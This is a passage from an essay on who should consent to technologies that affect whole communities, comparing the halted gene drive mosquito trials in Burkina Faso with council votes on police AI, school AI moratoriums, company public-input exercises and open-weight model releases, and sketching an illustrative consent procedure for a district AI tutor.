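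A refusal based on a false story about dengue is no better informed than an acceptance based on a false hope of less malaria. However, Tapsoba's worry about irreversible effects does not depend on a false story. T-invariant reports that some Burkinabè scientists blame the project's own communication. The project had run seminars, printed brochures and broadcast radio plays in local languages, but it never reached agreement with the organisations that opposed it. Barry and Barnhill (2025), in *Governing Emerging Technologies*, also treat the halt as a decision that involved sovereignty and legitimacy as well as science. The project had held meetings in a few villages for years, but these could not win it the support it needed in the capital.

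Target Malaria's defence is that it followed the law. In *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025), Jonathan Kayondo, who leads its work in Uganda, says of his Burkinabè colleagues, "They were not operating illegally." But the consortium also accepted the ruling, writing in a later statement that it respects governments' sovereignty and that national authorities "define the scope of our work". On this view, the project will not release mosquitoes without a village's agreement, but that agreement gives the village no claim against the state. Residents should hear this before they decide, since they might otherwise believe that their agreement is final.

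### What the Cartagena Protocol requires

A self-sustaining gene drive released with only Burkina Faso's permission could spread to any of its six neighbours: Mali, Niger, Benin, Togo, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. The main treaty on the subject is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Its parties are 173 states and the European Union, according to Think Global Health. The United States is not a party.

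The Protocol gives a country real control over modified organisms that someone ships to it for release. Its procedure, called advance informed agreement, has four main steps:

1. Before the first shipment, the exporter or the exporting state notifies the importing country and describes the organism.
2. The importing country acknowledges the notice within 90 days and makes sure that somebody assesses the risks.
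3. Within 270 days of the notice, it approves the import, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline.
4. If it does not answer in time, its silence does not count as consent.

This procedure works for a box of mosquito eggs shipped from London to Bobo-Dioulasso, but not for a mosquito that flies into Mali, because there is no shipment and no exporter to send a notice. The Protocol requires the releasing country to take measures to prevent such unintentional movements. If a release may lead to a crossing that is likely to significantly harm biodiversity, the country must also notify and consult the states that could be affected, but those states cannot refuse the release.

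The releasing country also judges first whether significant harm is likely, and a government that has just approved a drive as safe will seldom conclude that it endangers the country next door. It is also doubtful that a crossing is "unintentional" if the developers expect it and their plan depends on the drive spreading widely. If the parties treated foreseeable crossings as intentional, every country within reach would have a right to decide beforehand. The Protocol does not settle this, and its guidance on assessing gene drive risks is voluntary.

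The treaty also does not protect a village against its own government. It requires governments to consult the public when making decisions about modified organisms, but leaves the method to national law. The Convention's 2018 wording on free, prior and informed consent leaves governments similar discretion.

### What African regional bodies propose

On Unitaid's blog, the African Union argues that the response must be regional and continental because mosquitoes cross borders, and it promises consultation and consensus among member states. Its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has published guidance on analysing the risks of modified mosquitoes.

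The agency also brought the relevant governments together at a workshop on new technologies against malaria, held in Ouagadougou on 14 and 15 July 2025, a month before the release at Souroukoudingan. Target Malaria, which took part, lists participants from seven other West African countries, including all six of Burkina Faso's neighbours. Telling the neighbours was probably enough for a strain without a drive, but before a self-sustaining release, their governments would need the power to say no at such a meeting.

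In May 2026 about 50 regulators, scientists, ethics committee members and ministry officials from 15 African countries met in Accra to work on a regional plan for governing genetic methods of disease control. WHO's *African countries chart path for safe use of emerging genetic technologies* describes the plan, which AUDA-NEPAD and WHO lead. It aims to strengthen regulators, ethical oversight, environmental safeguards, community engagement and cooperation between countries. Participants also tried out a toolkit for finding risks and public concerns before a technology arrives. WHO's account mentions no village representatives at the meeting and no rule for the hardest case, in which one country wants a release and its neighbour does not.

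The journalist Samwel Doe Ouma reports that many African countries lack specific policies or legal mechanisms for approving and monitoring gene drives. A country with no agency to assess a proposal would struggle to use a right to refuse it. Campaigners quoted by GMWatch complain that the African Union endorsed gene drive research without a public debate or agreed international standards. The African Union can coordinate governments, but it is even further than they are from the people living with the mosquitoes.

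Some developers think the international talks have gone on too long. In *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, Lanzaro and Kormos (2025) argue that people who want a global framework first are confusing small trials with large deployments, when the two carry very different risks. They would let the host country regulate a confined trial, since they think only such a trial can measure the risks accurately. Both work for the University of California Malaria Initiative, which develops gene drives and hopes to test them.

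Their distinction holds if the trial really is confined, for instance because the drive is self-limiting or the site is a remote island. It may not hold for a self-sustaining drive on the mainland. If Najjar and colleagues are right about the risk of unintended spread, even a small release of such a drive needs the same agreement between countries as a large one.

### The votes on a moratorium

A moratorium would avoid disputes between countries by stopping releases everywhere. Campaigners proposed one for gene drives under the Convention on Biological Diversity in 2016 and 2018, and governments rejected it both times.

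The proposal returned in October 2025 at the Abu Dhabi congress of IUCN, the conservation union. IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), the text before the plenary, asked members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread in nature. It named gene drive organisms as an example and expressed concern about uncontrollable movement across borders. Research in containment could continue, and the restriction would last until a later congress voted to lift it. Read literally, the text covered the fertile males released at Souroukoudingan but not the sterile ones released in Bana.

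The moratorium failed by a single vote, according to Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). Members then adopted the policy that recognises communities' right to agree or not agree at every stage, under which each application is judged separately. Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025) puts support for the policy at 88%, so some members must have voted for both motions, which is consistent if they wanted a pause now and careful rules afterwards. Revive & Restore, which promotes genetic methods in conservation, celebrated the result, while Beyond GM, which campaigns against them, called it a loss for nature. IUCN said the policy neither supports nor opposes the technology.

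Scientists were also divided. T-invariant counts about 240 signatures on an open letter against the moratorium and more than 80 on one in favour, while Beyond GM gives over 100 for each. Opponents argued that a general ban would delay work against malaria and invasive species, and that each project should be assessed separately. Supporters replied that engineers were moving faster than the people who assess the risks.

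Neither vote binds a government, and both provide little evidence of what affected communities want. IUCN has over 1,500 members, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025) lists 39 Indigenous peoples' organisations among them, less than 3%. A moratorium would have protected villages that do not want the insects, but it would also have blocked releases in villages that do. Since the congress meets every four years, those villages would have had to wait until about 2029 for another vote. A pause until neighbouring countries have agreed on a procedure seems justified for self-sustaining drives, but it is hard to defend for a fertile strain that fades after some generations.

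### Where field plans stand in late 2026

No African country has yet had to decide whether to allow a gene drive release. Target Malaria's team in Uganda has no release planned, but it had expected to learn from the data from Burkina Faso's trial. Nakkazi reports that the halt to that trial could delay the Ugandan team's field studies and raise their cost.

Tanzania has made the most progress on a gene drive developed in Africa. Scientists at its Ifakara Health Institute, working with Imperial College London, have developed mosquitoes that block malaria parasites and could carry a drive, but have tested them only in containment. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that researchers and officials at a conference in Arusha in June 2026 described the technology as promising. Tanzania wants to alter its mosquitoes,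 while Target Malaria aims to reduce mosquito numbers in neighbouring Uganda. If both countries eventually released a drive, Uganda's could remove the insects that Tanzania had altered, so each government's choice would partly determine the other's.

Equatorial Guinea has partnered with Lanzaro and Kormos's group and is considering gene drives as part of its malaria strategy. In Djibouti, where Oxitec began releasing self-limiting mosquitoes in 2024, a new three-year study will examine whether modified mosquitoes can reduce malaria (LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*). Field evidence from Africa over the next few years will therefore probably come from self-limiting insects, which do not raise the full border problem.

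### Three rules for a conflict between levels

When a village, its government and the neighbouring countries disagree, they need a rule, set in advance, for whose answer counts. Three rules are worth comparing: any level may refuse, the highest level decides, or the most exposed people decide within limits that higher levels have already set.

| Rule | The halt of August 2025 | If Souroukoudingan had refused | A self-sustaining drive near a border |
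|---|---|---|---|
| Any level may refuse | Allowed, without reasons | No release there | Every country within reach can stop it |
| The highest level decides | Allowed, without reasons | The state could release anyway | The state decides for its neighbours, unless a regional body has power over it |
| The most exposed decide within limits | Allowed if the project broke a limit or new evidence of danger appeared | No release there | The countries within reach agree on limits, then communities decide |

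Letting any level refuse a release protects people best against something they cannot escape. It would have protected Souroukoudingan if the government had wanted the release and the village had not. But it also lets a government stop a release for bad reasons or no reason. Each extra country makes agreement less likely, just as each extra veto does within a village. If Burkina Faso and its six neighbours each had an independent 90% chance of accepting a drive, there would be only a 48% chance that all seven would accept it.

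The harm from such a refusal depends on what other ways of controlling malaria are available. Burkina Faso's reported malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). This happened without a gene drive, so a country that refuses one can still make progress. But Burkina Faso still had about 7.3 million cases in 2025, and reported deaths are probably well below the true number, since the estimate for 2023 was over 16,000.

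If the highest level of government decides, every dispute gets a decision, and someone can weigh the interests of the whole country. The main argument against this rule is that it fits what happened in Burkina Faso almost exactly. The state's permit and its halt were equally valid, and the village's agreement made no difference to either. The rule would also have let the state impose the mosquitoes on a village that had refused them. That is worse than what the government did, because residents would have to live with a change they had refused, whereas overruling their agreement leaves their surroundings as they were.

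The third rule gives the best result for a release whose effects stay mostly in one place. In July 2025 the Burkinabè authorities set limits through two permits with conditions, and the village then consented within those limits. Target Malaria maintains that it kept to the conditions, and the ministry has published no evidence that it broke them. Under this rule the ministry could have paused the work at once to investigate the allegation of intimidation, but to end the project it would have had to show that the allegation was true, that the project had broken a condition or that the mosquitoes were dangerous.

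But the ministry cannot be the only judge of whether a limit was broken. The rule depends on a court or another independent body that can hold the government to its own permits. That is unlikely under rulers who suspended the constitution. A project in such a country can honestly offer a village only a right to refuse, and should not present the village's acceptance as secure.

The people most exposed to a self-sustaining drive live in several countries, and no single government can set the limits for all of them. Each country the drive could plausibly reach should therefore be able to refuse before the first release, even though this makes agreement harder. Once those countries have agreed, the communities nearest the release sites could decide whether to host a release. A village elsewhere in the region could not keep the mosquitoes out after a release, so its government would need to ask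 the village before agreeing on its behalf.

### Overriding local rules on AI

The United States has a similar conflict over AI, except that the higher level of government wants fewer restrictions. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a draft federal law to override state rules, with exceptions that included child safety. Overriding a state's law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order cannot do it alone.

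Supporters of an override can argue that state AI laws also have effects across borders. Developers offer the same model in every state, so a strict California law can affect what Texans get, although they never voted for it. This is a fair reason for national rules on how developers build and test models. It is a weaker reason to override state laws on how local employers or hospitals use them, because those effects stay mostly within the state. Under the third rule, Congress would set minimum protections and let states add stricter ones for uses within their borders. The 2025 House provision would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so it would have removed the conditions people had attached to AI through their legislatures.

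People in countries that use a model but did not make it have even less say. No treaty gives their governments anything like advance informed agreement, which would require notice before a model arrives and would not treat silence as consent. A government can sometimes block a service after it has arrived. Italy's data protection authority did this to ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI changed its privacy notices and controls before the service returned about a month later. Italy is part of a market that companies do not want to lose. A small country that made the same demand might lose the service, and it could do little about an open-weight model that its residents had already downloaded. Within any of these countries, a language group or an occupation that objected would first have to persuade its own government, which would then have to persuade a company abroad.

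## Seeking agreement to AI deployments

Some American cities let their elected councils vote on AI systems before the police buy them, so a council can block a purchase. Several AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave, but even a well-run consultation is only advisory, because the company can ignore the answers.

### Council votes on police surveillance

In 2016 American campaigners began promoting laws called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group that wants such a law in Atlanta, counts 26 jurisdictions that have adopted one, with nearly 18 million residents. The laws also cover older equipment, but many recent disputes concern AI, particularly cameras that automatically read number plates. Despite the laws' name, the council makes the decision, and residents' role is to comment at a public meeting.

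NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, by an association of criminal defence lawyers, describes the usual requirements: an impact report, approval by elected officials, yearly reports and, in several places, a means of enforcement. San Francisco's law of 2019 is typical:

1. A city department reports how it would use the technology and what that would do to people's privacy.
2. A city technology committee drafts a policy on its use.
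3. The city publishes both documents at least 30 days before the elected Board of Supervisors considers them.
4. The supervisors adopt the policy if they find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy protects civil liberties.
5. The department reports on how it has used the technology.

People affected by a violation can sue if the city does not correct it within 30 days of a written complaint.

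The law has worked poorly for equipment the city already had. Departments were supposed to submit policies for it by December 2019, but the supervisors did not adopt their first policy until July 2021. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that 31 of the older technologies still had no approved policy, including 22 that belonged to the police. No office was responsible for checking that departments complied. The board that reviews the proposals for the technology committee consisted entirely of city employees.

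In March 2024, San Francisco's voters loosened the law themselves. They exempted police street cameras and some drones, and let the police use other new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for the supervisors' approval. A referendum is a legitimate way to make that choice, but the supervisors now vote on systems that the police may already depend on.

San Diego's council passed a similar law in 2022 and gave departments a year to submit their existing technology to it. According to KPBS (2023), the departments found hundreds of items to review, and none had reached the council when the year was nearly over. The council extended the deadline to September 2026. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) reports that the council narrowed the law in January 2024. The digital rights group EFF called this a "stunning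 reversal".

On 9 December 2025, after nearly six hours of testimony and debate, the council voted five to three to approve the continued use of 54 technologies, Tamrat reports. That averages less than seven minutes per technology. A month earlier, the city's privacy board had recommended that the police stop using their plate readers, and a council committee had voted unanimously to ignore the advice, according to ABC 10 News.

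Some councils have refused deployments. The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026) reports that in May 2026, after three hours of public comment, Berkeley renewed its plate readers for up to a year but put the police's proposed drones and other cameras out to competitive bidding. Among nearby cities that reconsidered their Flock contracts, Oakland and Richmond kept theirs, while El Cerrito, Mountain View and Santa Cruz cancelled. These refusals do not prove that the ordinances work, because a council can cancel a contract without any special law, but a scheduled public vote does give opponents a date and a decision to organise around.

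Laws that require only disclosure are weaker. New York City passed one in 2020, and the Brennan Center (2024) reports that an audit four years later found that the police were still withholding information. An earlier study of 14 local surveillance laws, summarised in Lawfare, described the laws as promising but warned that suppliers' nondisclosure agreements could keep councils from learning what they were buying.

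The main lesson for AI is that when systems stay on by default, delay has the same effect as approval. In San Francisco and San Diego, technology already in use stayed in use while officials missed their deadlines. A stronger law would require the city to switch off any system the council had not approved by a fixed date.

### The school restrictions of September 2026

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI (which produces text, images or other material on request) without holding a vote of families.

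In New York, the mayor and the schools chancellor announced a one-year AI moratorium for pupils up to eighth grade, or about age 14. It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 older pupils may use five approved products in limited trials, and there are exceptions for pupils with disabilities and multilingual learners.

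Families had influenced this decision by protesting. The city's draft rules in March left most uses by pupils to the judgement of individual teachers (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). Parents objected at public forums, and 29 of the 51 city council members argued in a letter that parents and teachers had not been sufficiently engaged on the draft (GovTech, *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption*, 2026). The chancellor conceded, "We missed the mark" (Chalkbeat, *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails*, 2026).

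But officials wrote the replacement themselves. Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026) reports that the main campaign coalition had wanted a two-year pause to develop a "democratic and durable" policy. The city instead created a group of pupils, parents, teachers and others to study the moratorium after it began and recommend what should follow.

Families would also have struggled to judge the policy. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs but would not name the programs, and had little data on how much AI schools were using. Chalkbeat obtained the list seven weeks later. It included a chatbot that the education department had built, and some companies denied that their products belonged on it (Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026)).

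*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators in Los Angeles blocked generative AI on pupils' devices without a decision by the elected school board, citing the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. Board members found out at the first meeting of their new committee on AI. One of them, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the moratorium but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board". Parents who had come to demand a moratorium learned that one was already in place. It covers an estimated 378,000 pupils, according to Mills Rodrigo, but LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) describes a block only on district-issued laptops and tablets. K-12 Dive reports that the committee is due to make its own recommendations by the end of the school year.

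Officials need less authority to withhold a tool than to impose one, just as an advisory board can stop a study without the power to enrol anyone in it. Schools had also adopted much of this software without asking families, so the moratoriums did not overturn an earlier agreement. New York's trials for older pupils are harder to justify this way because they introduce AI into lessons. The mayor's announcement describes vetted products and trained teachers, but no vote by the families in those classes.

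### Public exercises run by AI companies

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with the list Anthropic's staff had written.

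*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's list with one trained on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories. But it was a research model, and Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models in March 2024. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff had written with comments from outside experts.

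In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs" to AI, or ways of asking the public about AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The ten winners built prototypes, and in January 2024 OpenAI set up a team to develop their ideas. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and had compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others.

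Meta, which owns Facebook, has held larger discussions with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the first, in 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. A forum on chatbots in 2023 had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another in 2024 had about 900 from five other countries. Participants read balanced material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. In 2023 most supported letting chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it. Meta said the results would inform its work, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a forum influenced a particular feature. In 2025 the Stanford lab began a joint forum on AI agents with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal.

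These exercises improved on a consent notice because people heard other views before answering. But the companies chose the questions, which were about how a chatbot should behave, not whether to release it. A participant who thought a company should not build the product at all could not register this as a refusal. The translators, pupils and job applicants whom the products affect also had not authorized the participants to speak for them.

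### Why a poll is not consent

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The poll is good evidence of unease, but it does not show that the 64% have refused any AI deployment.

Someone who agrees in a poll that "AI is developing too fast" is not accepting or refusing any particular deployment. She may want companies to develop AI more slowly and still welcome an AI tutor for her son. Poll respondents also answer without learning about a proposal or hearing from both sides, and they do not expect their answers to settle anything. Nobody has authorised them to decide for others. A national sample of adults includes few of the people whom any one deployment will affect, and it leaves out children.

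Two surveys about schools illustrate the problem, since neither shows whether a district's families would accept a particular AI tutor on particular terms. Gardenswartz (2026), in *Poll*, reports that a growing majority of American voters worry about AI's effect on learning. Rubin, in *Survey*, reports that 77% of parents in a September survey wanted schools to teach effective use of AI tools. Campaigners could quote the first finding to support a moratorium, and software companies could quote the second to oppose one. The findings are compatible, since a parent can worry about AI and still want her daughter to learn to use it.

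Polls are still a useful check on people who claim to speak for a community. If a parents' group demands a ban but most parents in a random sample oppose the ban, officials should ask whom the group represents. A poll can also show that opinion has changed enough to justify a new decision.

### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI.

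The reasons for waiting until people agree are the same as for a self-sustaining gene drive. Nobody could opt out, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse. Asking for public support as well as scientific consensus is sensible, because experts can estimate a risk but have no special right to accept it for everyone else.

But the statement is only a few lines long and does not define whose support counts, how much is enough, or who would measure it. If buy-in meant a majority in polls, a well-funded advertising campaign might produce it. If it meant a vote in the country where the developer works, most of the people at risk would have no say. If every country had to agree, one government could keep a useful technology from all the others. The signatures are not a representative measure of public support, because people choose whether to sign.

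A more exact version could require informed national assemblies, then votes in legislatures and an agreement between states. It would also need a way to detect secret development, since a developer that ignored the ban would gain an advantage over those that waited.

### An AI tutor in a district of 20,000 pupils

The numbers in this illustrative case are invented. A school district of 20,000 pupils wants an AI tutor for mathematics in grades six to eight. These grades have about 4,600 pupils and about 40 mathematics teachers, in eight schools of 575 pupils each, with classes of 25. The supplier runs the tutor on its own servers, so the district can stop using it.

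*Permission.* The district needs the elected school board to approve a contract, and the school communities whose lessons will change to agree. The district will also test whether the tutor works, which makes the pupils research subjects, so each needs a parent's consent and should also agree personally. Unlike the Reddit users, they would know about the experiment. Asking permission mostly works here, because a pupil who declines can do the same exercises on paper. It works less well if nearly everyone else in the class uses the tutor and the teacher plans lessons around it. The district could therefore leave out any class in which more than five pupils decline.

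*Boundary.* The people most affected are the pupils in these grades, their families and their teachers, and the district has a list of all of them. Fifth graders will start using the tutor next year, so their parents should receive the same information. This step works far better here than it does for mosquitoes.

*Representatives.* A panel of 16 parents, ten pupils and ten staff, drawn by lot from volunteers, would negotiate the terms but not give final consent. If 3% of the families were recent immigrants, 16 parents chosen at random would include none of them 61% of the time, so the district should reserve seats for small groups. The teachers' union would negotiate separately over workload and jobs. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026) includes a toolkit with sample demands to bargain, contract language and resolutions for school committees.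 The association wants AI kept out of public education until people fully understand its risks, so the panel should also hear from teachers who want to use the tutor.

*Data terms.* The contract forbids the supplier to train models on pupils' conversations and requires it to delete the conversations at the end of the year. Keeping them out of training avoids having to remove them from a model later. Because the district is a paying customer, it can enforce these terms better than Te Hiku could enforce its licence against OpenAI. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Microsoft made safety and privacy commitments in December 2026, but a district should put such promises into its own contract. It should also pay someone to check compliance, since even legal limits on data sharing may be broken. The Voice of San Francisco reports that police in San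 Francisco and Oakland had shared plate-reader data with federal agencies, apparently in breach of state law.

Families receive a short explanation in their own languages of what the tutor does, its known errors, what nobody yet knows about it and who will monitor it. A critic and a supporter speak at each school. Independent interviewers then test 400 randomly chosen parents. If 80% answer a question correctly, the margin of error is about four percentage points. With only 50 parents from each school, the margin for a single school is about 11 points, so the results are a fair measure of the district but can only roughly indicate a problem at one school. If fewer than 80% understand an essential point, the district explains it again and postpones the vote.

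*Decision.* Each school decides for itself, which a village inside a mosquito's flight range cannot do. Families have one vote per pupil, and may approve any of three options: the tutor, extra human tutoring for the same money, or no change. A school joins the trial if three conditions hold:

- more of the families who vote approve of the tutor than do not;
- those who approve make up at least 30% of all its families, or 173 votes in a school of 575;
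- most of its mathematics teachers approve.

The second condition prevents a handful of enthusiasts from deciding. A minimum turnout would be worse, because opponents could defeat the proposal by staying at home. A simple majority is enough for a trial that the school can stop, so the minority vetoes discussed earlier are unnecessary. If human tutoring wins more approval than the AI tutor, the board has to explain in public why it would not buy human tutoring instead. The weakest part of the plan is that pupils' votes are only advisory, even though they are the ones who will use the tutor.

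The trial needs 80 classes, so at least four schools have to join. Each teacher uses the tutor in a randomly chosen half of their classes, so that the evaluator does not mistake the effect of a good teacher for the effect of the tutor.

| Time | What happens | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| September | The district publishes the proposal and its alternatives | All families in the district |
| October | An outside body draws the panel | 16 parents, 10 pupils, 10 staff |
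| November to December | The panel questions the supplier and its critics, then negotiates | The panel, for five paid days |
| January | Schools hold meetings, and interviewers test understanding | 400 parents in the test |
| February | Each school votes | Up to 4,600 family votes, about 40 teachers, and the pupils |
| March | The school board votes on the contract | The elected board |
| September to January | The first half of the trial runs | 40 classes with the tutor, 40 without |
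| February | An outside evaluator publishes the halfway results | About 2,000 pupils |
| May | The participating schools vote on whether to continue | Families and teachers |
| June | The contract ends unless the board renews it | The elected board |

A trial of this size can detect only large effects. Pupils in the same class have the same lessons, so their scores resemble one another. If 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes, 1,000 pupils in 40 classes provide about as much information as 217 pupils chosen independently. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations, which is large for a school programme. The evaluator should tell families that the trial could miss a smaller loss.

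The agreement lists in advance what stops the trial:

- At the halfway test, the tutor's classes are more than 0.2 standard deviations behind. A tutor with no effect would fail by chance about 2% of the time, while one that really set pupils back by 0.3 would fail about 85% of the time.
- Reviewers check 200 random conversations a week and find mathematical errors in more than ten. A tutor that made errors in 8% of conversations would exceed this limit in about nine weeks out of ten.
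- The tutor gives a dangerous answer to a pupil in distress. One confirmed case is enough for an immediate pause.
- The supplier changes the model or the terms without the district's agreement.

The last trigger may be the hardest to use. Action Network's campaign page *Tell Google* alleges that Google told New York's schools to accept its AI product or lose its search function. Education Week describes a planned "on/off switch" for AI that schools will have to decide about, which sounds milder. Either way, a district that relies on one company for its basic software may find it hard to enforce its terms, so it should have paper exercises and another program ready before the trial begins.

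*Override.* The board promises in advance not to impose the tutor on a school that votes no. It can still reject the tutor after a school votes yes, for example because of the cost, but it must publish its reasons. Administrators cannot make either decision alone, as they did in Los Angeles. Higher levels of government can still overrule this arrangement. A state could forbid the tutor or require one in every district, and the federal government could override a state's protections.

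### Releasing a model's weights

The same eight steps are much less helpful if a developer wants to publish the weights (the trained parameters) of a powerful general-purpose model. Publishing them would let anyone remove the model's safeguards.

| Step | The nearest thing the developer could do | Where it holds or breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Ask testers and data donors individually, and obtain any official permit | Holds for them, but breaks for people whom later users affect |
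| Boundary | Treat the whole world as affected | Breaks, because no smaller group contains the effects |
| Representatives | Ask governments or a global assembly | Breaks, because neither can accept on everyone's behalf |
| Data terms | Leave out disputed data before training | Holds before release, but cannot reach copies afterwards |
| Information | Publish tests, including tests of retrained copies | Holds for known dangers, but breaks for future uses |
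| Decision | Announce the options and the voting rule in advance | Breaks without an agreed group of voters |
| Stages | Offer access on its own servers first | Holds until the weights leave those servers |
| Override | Accept a ban by its own government | Holds in one country before release, and nobody can recall copies |

A global assembly would be informative but would have a weak mandate. If it had 1,000 members, each would represent about eight million people who had never heard of them. Requiring every government to agree would protect people better, but it would block nearly every release. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 99% chance of accepting a release, all of them would accept it only 14% of the time.

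Releasing a model in stages is the most useful measure. The developer could first run the model on its own servers, where it can correct faults and cut off abusers. It could then let outside researchers retrain the model on those servers and look for dangerous abilities. It would publish the weights last, after an independent body had reviewed the results. The decision to publish needs the most support because, unlike the earlier stages, it can't be reversed.

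OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, watched for misuse in between, and reported no strong evidence of it. The delay gave researchers time to study the model, but OpenAI alone decided when to continue, and it could not recall a version once published.

Sharing the weights with a trusted group is less secure than keeping them on the developer's servers. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly. The leak resembled the escape of the rabbit virus from Wardang Island, where a restricted test became a general release that nobody had decided on. Researchers should therefore run their tests on the developer's servers, even though this gives them less freedom.

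A refusal would also give up some benefits. Once a model is public, a language group can adapt it and run it on its own machines without depending on a foreign company, which is roughly the independence that Te Hiku wanted. Researchers can examine it without the developer's permission. A developer may also argue that holding back achieves little because a competitor will soon publish something similar. That argument is strong if equally capable weights are already public, since one more release adds little risk. It is much weaker for the first model with a dangerous ability, because every developer could use the same excuse.

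A developer can have good reasons to publish a model's weights, but it cannot truthfully claim the affected community's consent. It would have to defend the release the way governments defend policies, by showing that the benefits justify risks some people never accepted.

### Would asking stall useful tools?

In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, the education writer Jaime Casap, who used to work for Google, argues that fear of AI will deprive children of help they need. His example is an AI reading screener in New Mexico, a state that has been under a court order since 2018 to improve results for its most underserved pupils. Taking another year to decide carefully does not help a child who needs help with reading now.

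The tutor procedure takes a year before the first lesson, and applying it to every product would be unworkable. New York flagged 38 programs, and giving each one a panel of 36 people for five days would take 6,840 person-days. San Diego's backlog suggests that sending hundreds of items through one process causes delays.

Tools that carry less risk should need a lighter approval process. According to the San Francisco Controller's Office, San Jose does this with surveillance technology. City staff rate each use as low, medium or high risk, and only high-risk uses go to the council. A school district could approve whole categories, such as spell checkers or bus-route planning software, and keep the full procedure for systems that teach children, mark their work or monitor them. People outside the department that wants the tool should set the rating, since the department has a reason to call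 everything low-risk.

Delay also does less harm when a tool's benefits are uncertain. Waiting a year would deprive 4,600 pupils of the tutor's help if it works, but would protect them if it makes them worse at mathematics. Keierleber describes the benefits of AI in schools as unclear, and a district could find out faster from a small trial than by buying the tool for every classroom. Where there is already good evidence that a tool helps and pupils can easily stop using it, a district could start at once with individual consent and hold the collective vote later.

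The procedure costs little compared with the contract it governs. At $150 a day, the panel in the example would cost $27,000. The larger risk is that routine consultation wears people out until only activists and salespeople attend the meetings.

### Has elected government already agreed?

Steel's argument that communities consent through democratic government is stronger for a school tutor than for most of the earlier cases. The district has an elected board whose members live nearby, and families can vote them out. An additional ballot could weaken the board by letting it blame voters for a bad decision. It could also give too much power to parents with the most time to campaign.

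But elections give officials the authority to decide, which does not help if they never use it. The elected school board in Los Angeles did not know its own district's policy. San Francisco's supervisors gave themselves the power to vote on technologies, and six years later they had still not voted on 31 of them. Elections also combine many issues, so a vote for a board member who promises smaller classes is little evidence of what the voter thinks about an AI tutor. Pupils cannot vote, and in most places neither can parents who are not citizens.

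One compromise, modeled on the surveillance laws, is for elected officials to keep the final decision but make it in public, about a named technology, after publishing what it does. That is probably enough for most AI that a city or school buys, provided the system stays off until they vote. A separate ballot is worth the trouble when a system changes daily life for a group that has little influence in elections, as the tutor does for pupils and immigrant families.

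Elected governments provide much less consent for an open-weight release. Few legislatures have voted on any particular model, and a government that approved one could agree only on behalf of its own citizens, even though copies would also spread to other countries.
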